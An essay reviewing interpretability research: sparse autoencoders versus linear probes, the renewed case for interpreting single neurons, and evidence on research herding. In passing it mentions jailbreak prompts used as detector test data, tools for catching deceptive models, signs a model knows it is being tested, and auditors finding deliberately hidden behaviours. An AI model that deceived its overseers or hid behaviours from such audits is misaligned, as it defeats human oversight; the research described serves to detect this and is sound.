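Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of W₂ holds the pattern for one feature. Training minimises this loss:

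loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The other term, scaled by λ, penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers name the features after training, often by having a language model read the passages that activate each one, and do not specify in advance which concepts the SAE should find.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and an SAE has three features, with the patterns (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal text and (0.6, 0.8) for chemistry. If a passage produces the activations (3, 4), the SAE can rebuild them exactly as French at strength 3 plus legal text at strength 4, or as chemistry at strength 5. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so with λ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, and training favours chemistry. It does so even if the passage is a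 French contract, because the loss doesn't measure whether the features match the passage's content.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. In the example, the loss is lowest with chemistry at 4.95, not 5. Later designs avoid this. TopK, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

### From a one-layer model to frontier models

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. One of those features responded to Arabic script in a way that no single neuron did. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.

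One of the authors then scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant that the feature or neuron was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the scorer could not guess what a typical neuron stood for. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, the layer kept 79% of its contribution to the model's predictions.

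This was good evidence that SAE features are easier to read than neurons. The paper did not show whether they are useful, because it compared them only with neurons and not with other ways of doing a practical task. Bricken and colleagues also looked for an objective measure of an SAE's quality and found none that satisfied them. Cunningham and colleagues had reported similar features in larger models a few weeks earlier. The two groups worked independently, though both were following up Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition.

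Making SAEs work on large models then became "a major priority" for Anthropic's team, which reported in May 2024 that it had done so with Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly et al., *Scaling Monosemanticity*). Anthropic also released a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers because the team had amplified features related to the bridge. OpenAI published SAEs for GPT-4 in June. At the end of July, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Christopher Potts of Stanford University notes in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a commentary on a rap song about interpretability, that Gemma Scope took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Potts estimates that reproducing it would cost at least $210,000, which is a lot for a university but very little for Google.

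*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) includes a timeline of eight new SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, six of them between late April and the end of July 2024. A Scopus database search in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) for "mechanistic interpretability", the branch of the field that includes SAEs, found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. These counts cover more than SAEs and miss much of the work, since researchers in this area often publish on websites and forums. By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues had collected 138 studies of SAEs in language processing for *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), most of them from 2024 onwards.

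None of these figures gives the share of interpretability research that went into SAEs, so the best evidence comes from people in the field. Potts recalls that from May 2024 to March 2025 people often used "mech-interp" to mean only SAEs, and that junior researchers were baffled to hear of other approaches. Potts is not neutral, having helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did badly. But DeepMind's team also wrote that it had put a lot of its energy into SAEs, as had much of the interpretability community.

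### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already be useful for something simpler. The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests, whether or not the model refuses them. A good detector has to work on kinds of request that its developers did not foresee. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here because a detector built on a few clean concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

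The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. It made others harmless without changing their text, for instance by asking only how many words they contained. The team also tested the detectors on unfamiliar material, using a separate set of 3,850 examples. These came from other sources and included innocent requests that sound toxic, new jailbreaks, and new ways of making harmful text harmless.

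The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The team measured how often a detector scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set.

The SAE detectors did worse. A single feature could not even fit the training data. About 20 features together fit it and did well on new requests of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected an advantage. DeepMind had trained these SAEs on ordinary text, so the team trained them further on conversations, which closed about half the gap.

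Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. The team trained a linear probe on activations that an SAE had reconstructed and compared it with a probe trained on the originals. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, the probe on reconstructed activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of request but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, where the detector had to generalise.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected such differences before training the detectors, which also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly favoured the probe in the comparison.

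The researchers decided to lower the priority of fundamental SAE research, at least for a while, and to look at other topics, such as how models differ before and after training. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They did not think SAEs were useless, and said the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited three outside studies with disappointing results for SAEs in probing, removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations).

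Those studies were less independent than they seem. Two people who signed DeepMind's post, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the probing study, and a third, Arthur Conmy, worked on the knowledge-removal study. Only the steering study, AxBench, came from a separate group. The studies still add more than four repetitions of one experiment would, because they covered different tasks.

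### More datasets, random models and known answers

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probing study on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence follows from another. They tested ordinary conditions and harder ones, such as very few examples, mislabelled examples, and test data unlike the training data. Most experiments simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. Adding SAEs to the options produced no consistent improvement. In a direct comparison, SAE probes beat the standard ones on only 2.2% of datasets.

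One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", described the English examples well but did not indicate that the feature was specific to English.

In October 2024, Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this was because Anthropic used a single dataset and a weak rival method. Anthropic's SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from the whole text, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

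Later designs have not changed this result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat earlier ones on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

Other researchers questioned the evidence that features are readable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Researchers usually score a feature by having a language model describe it, then checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, especially in larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

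Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 and found that the trained model had much richer features. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found a clear difference in their smallest models. They found another difference that the usual scores do not measure. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A high score therefore does not prove that an SAE has found something the model learned, even though SAEs do find different features in trained and random networks.

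In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made their own data so that they would know the true features. They created 3,200 features, mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four SAE designs on these lists. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, every design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

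When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. But Korznikov and colleagues had set TopK to use the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in another synthetic experiment, raising that number from 20 to 50 cut TopK's recovery from 98.4% to 23.4%.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with SAEs whose feature patterns had to stay close to random starting points:

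| Test | Ordinary SAE | Patterns kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is less damaging to SAEs than it looks. "Close to random" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a pattern turn by up to 37 degrees. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, such a turn can align a pattern with a real concept about thirty times as well as chance would, so the SAEs still had plenty of room to learn. With the patterns completely fixed, SAEs accounted for only 0.58 of the variation and scored 0.57–0.62 on changing facts, although they sometimes matched ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

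### The case for sparse autoencoders

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a public exchange with DeepMind's team that probing was the wrong test. Marks said that even an SAE that found every concept in a model might not produce better detectors, because detectors that rely on a few sensible concepts may not generalise better. Marks added that when a method outside interpretability performs better, the result should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not only of SAEs. A DeepMind researcher replied that losing by a small margin would have been acceptable, but a wide gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether even a perfect SAE should outperform the alternatives. The disagreement depends partly on whether a model represents harmful intent as one concept, which nobody knows.

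According to Marks, interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect the data to train a probe. For example, a model might report what is true, or it might report what its human supervisors believe. If the supervisors write the labels, the two behaviors produce the same answers on the training data, and a probe cannot separate them. In principle, a researcher could find the unwanted concept among an SAE's features and remove it. Marks and colleagues had done something like this with a profession classifier that relied on gender, without data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that such cases would often arise if developers spent as much effort on collecting data as they do on interpretability.

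The case for SAEs is stronger for exploration. A probe finds only what somebody has decided to look for, while an SAE offers thousands of candidate features that may suggest a new question. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe when the target is known, and consider SAEs more compelling for discovery or for comparing many questions with one set of features. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, an SAE feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences led them to suspect labelling errors in a well-known dataset. An ordinary probe also flagged such sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled ones.

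Some of the bad results on steering may be due to poor labels. Labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, which is not always what the feature does to the model's output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled features differently and found that SAEs could then match a baseline from AxBench that retrains a small part of the model. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of steering a model into a chosen language, in which a method that used the activations directly scored 84.5 and a similar one that used SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain some of the difference.

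Anthropic was still using and developing SAEs in 2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them "a valuable tool" for studying safety problems, such as signs that a model knows it is being tested. Researchers start from a worrying conversation and look for the features behind it, but even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of them about grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn. A model acting as judge preferred its features to those of an ordinary SAE 77% of the time as a full description of a turn, but they were worse at telling one turn from another (74% against 95%). The comparison doesn't show whether either SAE works better than having a model read the conversation.

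Anthropic has also been working on alternatives to SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs taught the company a great deal but that their output is still complex, and it introduces a tool that turns activations directly into text. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, and they question whether a second network is needed.

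### Why strong baselines came so late

Kantamneni and colleagues published their study in February 2025, sixteen months after Anthropic's one-layer result. They knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, both from the previous autumn. A lack of resources does not explain the delay, since linear probes need little compute and Potts says the Stanford group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget.

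One reason is that many people hoped SAEs would lead to a complete list of a model's concepts, which researchers could then search for dangerous ones. No probe could provide such a list, so anyone with that hope would not have worried much about an SAE doing worse than a probe on a single task. Marks, who expected less of SAEs, agreed that people who had counted on a complete and accurate list should now reconsider.

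The available measurements also encouraged researchers to keep refining SAEs. Researchers could measure how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of features, but not whether it had found the right concepts. They could therefore claim progress with each new design. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the eight designs as probes, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

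Some leading researchers were wary of benchmarks on principle. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic had argued that researchers in a young field need room to explore without fixed measures of success. Potts is sympathetic, having seen benchmarks keep researchers working on old ideas, but thinks that without benchmarks, well-known groups get attention whatever they produce. Potts had written in August 2024 that the "rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature", and believes such criticism had little effect until influential insiders agreed. That would fit reputational herding, but DeepMind's team cited AxBench, an outside study, among its reasons for changing course.

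Free tools made it easier to join SAE research. A student could download Gemma Scope and look up its features on a public website, Neuronpedia, without paying to train an SAE. Gemma Scope also made the correction easier, because Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on its SAEs.

The convergence on SAEs looks more like herding than the spread of DeepMind's rule for training compute does. The early papers were public and anyone could inspect the features, so it was not a pure cascade. But those papers showed that the features were readable, and few teams had evidence that the features were useful before committing to SAEs. A large laboratory still had good reason to try SAEs, because the problem they address is important and the only way to find out whether they work on a frontier model is to train some on one. It is harder to justify so many teams refining the method before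 anyone had properly compared it with a linear probe.

Potts considers the later loss of interest just as irrational, because the evidence showed only that SAEs are the wrong tool for some tasks. The evidence was also narrower than the number of studies suggests. DeepMind's test and the main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues both used versions of Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from the same collection. Kantamneni and colleagues did, however, repeat their core results on a Llama model with another group's SAEs.

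## The belief that single neurons cannot be interpreted

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had largely given up on studying a network's neurons one at a time. The belief that single neurons cannot be interpreted grew out of work on image models around 2020, and much of the field later applied it to language models. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability start-up Goodfire tested it again and found that many neurons are fairly easy to interpret. The earlier evidence was real, but most of it came from old or very small models and weak tools, and few people checked whether it still held for newer models.

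### The evidence against neurons

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Many neurons in its early layers respond to something simple, such as a curve. Deeper in the network, one neuron responds to the faces and legs of cats but also to the fronts of cars. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* later used this neuron to explain the problem to general readers.

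In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, also found that a car feature in the same network seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata recounts in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they thought the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover. They could interpret almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. A network can overlap its representations of concepts that rarely occur together, because they will seldom interfere with each other.

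Suppose a network has to store three concepts in two numbers. It can use the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two stored numbers by that concept's pattern and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. But if each concept occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, any given pair occurs together in only 1 in 10,000 inputs, so the network can store the third concept with few errors. If the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic.

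In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data for *Toy Models of Superposition*. The networks packed in extra concepts like this when the concepts were rare enough. But the paper also described how applying a step such as ReLU to each neuron separately, as some layers do, encourages the network to give each neuron its own concept. The theory therefore left open how polysemantic the neurons of a real language model would be.

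In 2023, measurements on language models seemed to confirm that single neurons cannot be interpreted. OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. According to the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of these explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. The post adds that every serious attempt to interpret neurons outside toy models had found polysemantic ones. In Anthropic's one-layer study later that year, the typical neuron scored zero for interpretability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that most neurons in ordinary networks seem to perform many functions, and proposes training models with far fewer connections.

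### A fairer comparison with sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in a language model are in layers called MLPs. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and multiplies it by a fixed pattern. It adds the result to the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, pointed out in January 2026 that earlier comparisons between SAEs and neurons had used an MLP layer's outputs. Each output sums the contributions of thousands of neurons, so it is bound to look harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. The team compared SAE features with the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B on a simple grammar test, with examples such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They looked for the smallest set of neurons or features that would preserve the model's choice when they held all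 the others at their average values.

Using activations instead of outputs made these sets about 100 times smaller. SAEs kept a slight lead until the team also adopted a better way of estimating each neuron's influence. A set of about 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly and was as compact as the best SAE result.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. However, 257 neurons is a lot to read for one easy question, and the team acknowledged that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

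Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that some of the alternatives to neurons had features that copied single neurons. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate an MLP layer. In 13 publicly available transcoders, features that closely copied a single neuron typically produced about half or more of the activity in late layers. They also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points to see which features appeared in both. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 repeatable ones, close to the number of neurons in the layer it imitated (20,480, counting positive and negative activations separately).

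Transcoders still had some advantages. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the transcoder's best feature did so for 75.6% of the phrases, while neurons did so for almost none. Neurons were as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the full range of activations. In one example, the Russian word for "red" activated three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder features that combined a few neurons isolated the colour better.

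### Were the classic examples misread?

Cammarata argues in an essay that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads the combination in which a car seemed to be hidden among dog neurons, and knows of no second published example of such a circuit.

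The evidence on the last layer is stronger because it comes from an experiment. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, retrained the network with later improvements in network design but kept its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks overlap unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had more neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind.

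For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated responses were extensions of a neuron's original job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Another, for the Titanic, also seemed to respond to unrelated text, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding words.

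Other work suggests that the old measurements were poor. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined GPT-2 neurons that respond to a particular word and found that 67.3% responded to the word largely regardless of its meaning. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might look polysemantic even though it detects only the word.

These results depend on what counts as one concept. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the concept is mammals and two if the concepts are species. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, and so looks polysemantic to anyone who doesn't know the concept. Readers can also mistake two concepts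 for one, since they can usually find something the two have in common if they look hard enough.

Cammarata says that the exact percentage depends on such choices and matters little. But because it depends on them, the change from 1.7% to 90% is not a measure of progress. The 1.7% figure required a short explanation to predict most of a neuron's activity in an old model, while the 90% figure gives most weight to strong activations in a modern model.

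### Removing weak activations and describing the rest

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons ("experts"). For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

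Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but a 2.9% rise in error is roughly what one would expect from making the model a third smaller. Under the 2020 scaling law, doubling a model's parameters lowers its error by about 5%. The weak activations therefore contribute something that descriptions of the strong ones don't cover.

The team also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether another model could use them. Given a description, the other model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but this task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with these simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Most of the neurons had one role or one that mattered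 far more than the others, though the team says some are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name John when the model is asked about password-cracking software, for the program John the Ripper, and when it is asked about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron looks like a clear case of polysemanticity. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

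This result is narrower than it may sound, because a neuron could add different concepts in different contexts without ever adding two at once. But it addresses a practical worry, since someone investigating a particular answer mainly needs to know what each neuron contributed to it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

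*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness SAEs also showed in DeepMind's test. But neurons need no labels or extra training, so they may still be useful where nobody has examples of the problem. They steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

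### Objections to the new results

Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. It rose in the other three families too:

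| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures suggest that a complete account of what a model does on each token gets longer as models grow, but they don't show that individual neurons are harder to interpret in large models. Part of the increase in length may come from the method. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount and a stricter test.

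The same study found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out a group of neurons that the model uses on every token. Including them raises the share of neurons kept to about 18%, although a better selection needs only 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how those models assign tokens to experts. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model.

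The choice of text may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This objection is important for safety because a description that works on ordinary text could fail in the unusual situations where a model misbehaves.

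The new work doesn't directly address some older evidence against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to reconcile some of the evidence. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the 2022 theory was sound but researchers applied it to the wrong part of the model. The argument is largely theoretical.

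### A fair reading that went unchecked

Researchers originally had good reason to turn away from neurons. They looked at neurons, often could not make sense of them, and said so publicly. Anyone could inspect the same networks, so this was not a pure information cascade. The neurons may also have been harder to interpret then. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs, including the gated neurons in Llama, may favour sparser activity, which fits Cammarata's experience with the retrained InceptionV1.

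The evidence was less independent than it looked, though. Cammarata helped find the InceptionV1 examples and later started OpenAI's 2023 project to explain neurons. Olah worked on the InceptionV1 examples, the toy models and Anthropic's one-layer study. Gurnee and colleagues found many polysemantic neurons in another family of language models in 2023, so the belief did not rest on one group's work. But they also found that small combinations of neurons often represented a concept cleanly, which could have encouraged more work on neurons.

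Herding better explains why the belief lasted. The largest improvement in Arora and colleagues' study came from measuring neurons before the layer added them together, which required no new tool. The model they used came out in July 2024, so any interpretability team could have done this about a year and a half earlier. Arora and colleagues note that recent work on circuit tracing had not used neuron activations as a baseline. A few researchers kept studying neurons throughout, but most new methods started from the assumption that neurons were unsuitable.

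Some papers still repeat the claim on thin evidence. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) describes language model neurons as densely entangled and cites the 2022 paper on toy models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, says more cautiously that neurons often respond to concepts that people see as unrelated. That is compatible with most of the new findings, because Cammarata argues that many of those concepts only seem unrelated.

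### The rush back to neurons

By November 2026, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) had described the return to neurons as a recent trend. Some of the enthusiasm went well beyond the evidence. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, one researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history. Christopher Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata, who calls the essay a working hypothesis, agreed that some people had taken its claims too far.

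Business interest came quickly too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI needed better tools for its own investigations, so the talks are not evidence of herding. But a purchase for more than $5 billion could cause herding, because rivals would see that OpenAI had spent billions on Goodfire without seeing what had persuaded it. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim that neurons are readable.

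The new claim already has broader support than the case for SAEs had at a similar stage. The studies used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and several different methods. The studies are not fully independent, since Cammarata worked on both of Goodfire's, people in Anthropic's fellows programme worked on two others, and Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. Checking the results also takes little compute, because the neurons are already part of every open model and nobody has to train a second network. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained classifiers within two months of Cammarata's essay, whereas it took over a year for SAEs to get a broad comparison of that kind.

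Not every large team has followed. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models down into interpretable parts, whether neurons or features. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions. The 90% figure, probably the most quoted number in the debate, still comes only from Goodfire's own preliminary audits, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

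## What studies of other sciences show

Five cases are too few to show how often convergence misleads researchers, and nobody can rerun the history of AI with less convergence. Biology and psychology provide larger samples, with thousands of published claims. Some are backed by many independent teams and others by a few people who work together, and later researchers have checked many of them.

### Independent teams and results that hold up

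Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. They compared the claims with data from automated experiments that exposed cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how the genes responded. A claim counted as replicated if the data showed the gene's activity changing in the claimed direction, which a random guess would get right about half the time.

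Many of the automated results varied with the type of cell or the dose, so Danchev and colleagues focused on the 21,181 that were consistent. Claims that rested mostly on one paper replicated about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 73% for claims with about seven supporting papers.

They then took 2,493 claims with support from more than one paper and measured how independent the papers were. They counted a community as centralised if a few scientists had written most of the papers on a claim. The odds ratios below compare the highest value of each measure in the data with the lowest:

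| Measure | Odds ratio for replicating |
|---|---|
| Support from other papers | 23.2 |
| Different authors | 6.3 |
| Different methods | 6.3 |
| Different earlier papers cited | 5.5 |
| Centralised community | 0.36 |

For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had an 80% chance of replicating, an odds ratio of 0.36 would mean a 59% chance for a claim from the most centralised community. A claim supported by many papers, all from a centralised community, was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. Similarly, when five AI laboratories adopt a rule that only one of them has tested, the other four adoptions add little evidence for it.

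Authors who worked together also tended to use the same methods and cite the same earlier work, so it is hard to tell which kind of overlap causes errors. Overlap may also not cause them at all. Outsiders may take up a claim only if it works when they try it themselves, which would leave only the people who first made the weak claims to repeat them. But papers with authors in common agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers without, which suggests that teams are not good at catching their own mistakes.

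### How a weak claim becomes established

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. Many specialists thought that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg collected the 242 papers that discussed this idea up to October 2007 and mapped the 675 citations used to support their statements about it.

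Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported data that supported the belief. Six others reported data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the others. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four favourable papers received 94% of the citations to all ten. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the favourable four, so a preference for a well-known group can't explain the difference.

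Most authors didn't mention the contrary data, and nobody rebutted it. Review articles spread the favourable version, and about 95% of the citation chains in the network ran through four reviews by one research group. Some authors also stated as fact that the protein appears before other damage does, citing papers that had only suggested this or had not discussed it. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals on the subject and found distorted citations in eight.

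Greenberg thought this might be an information cascade, but it fits the model only loosely. In the model, one modest public test can break a cascade, but here six public results did not, probably because people who relied on the reviews never heard of them. Publishing a correction is not enough if the most widely read papers leave it out.

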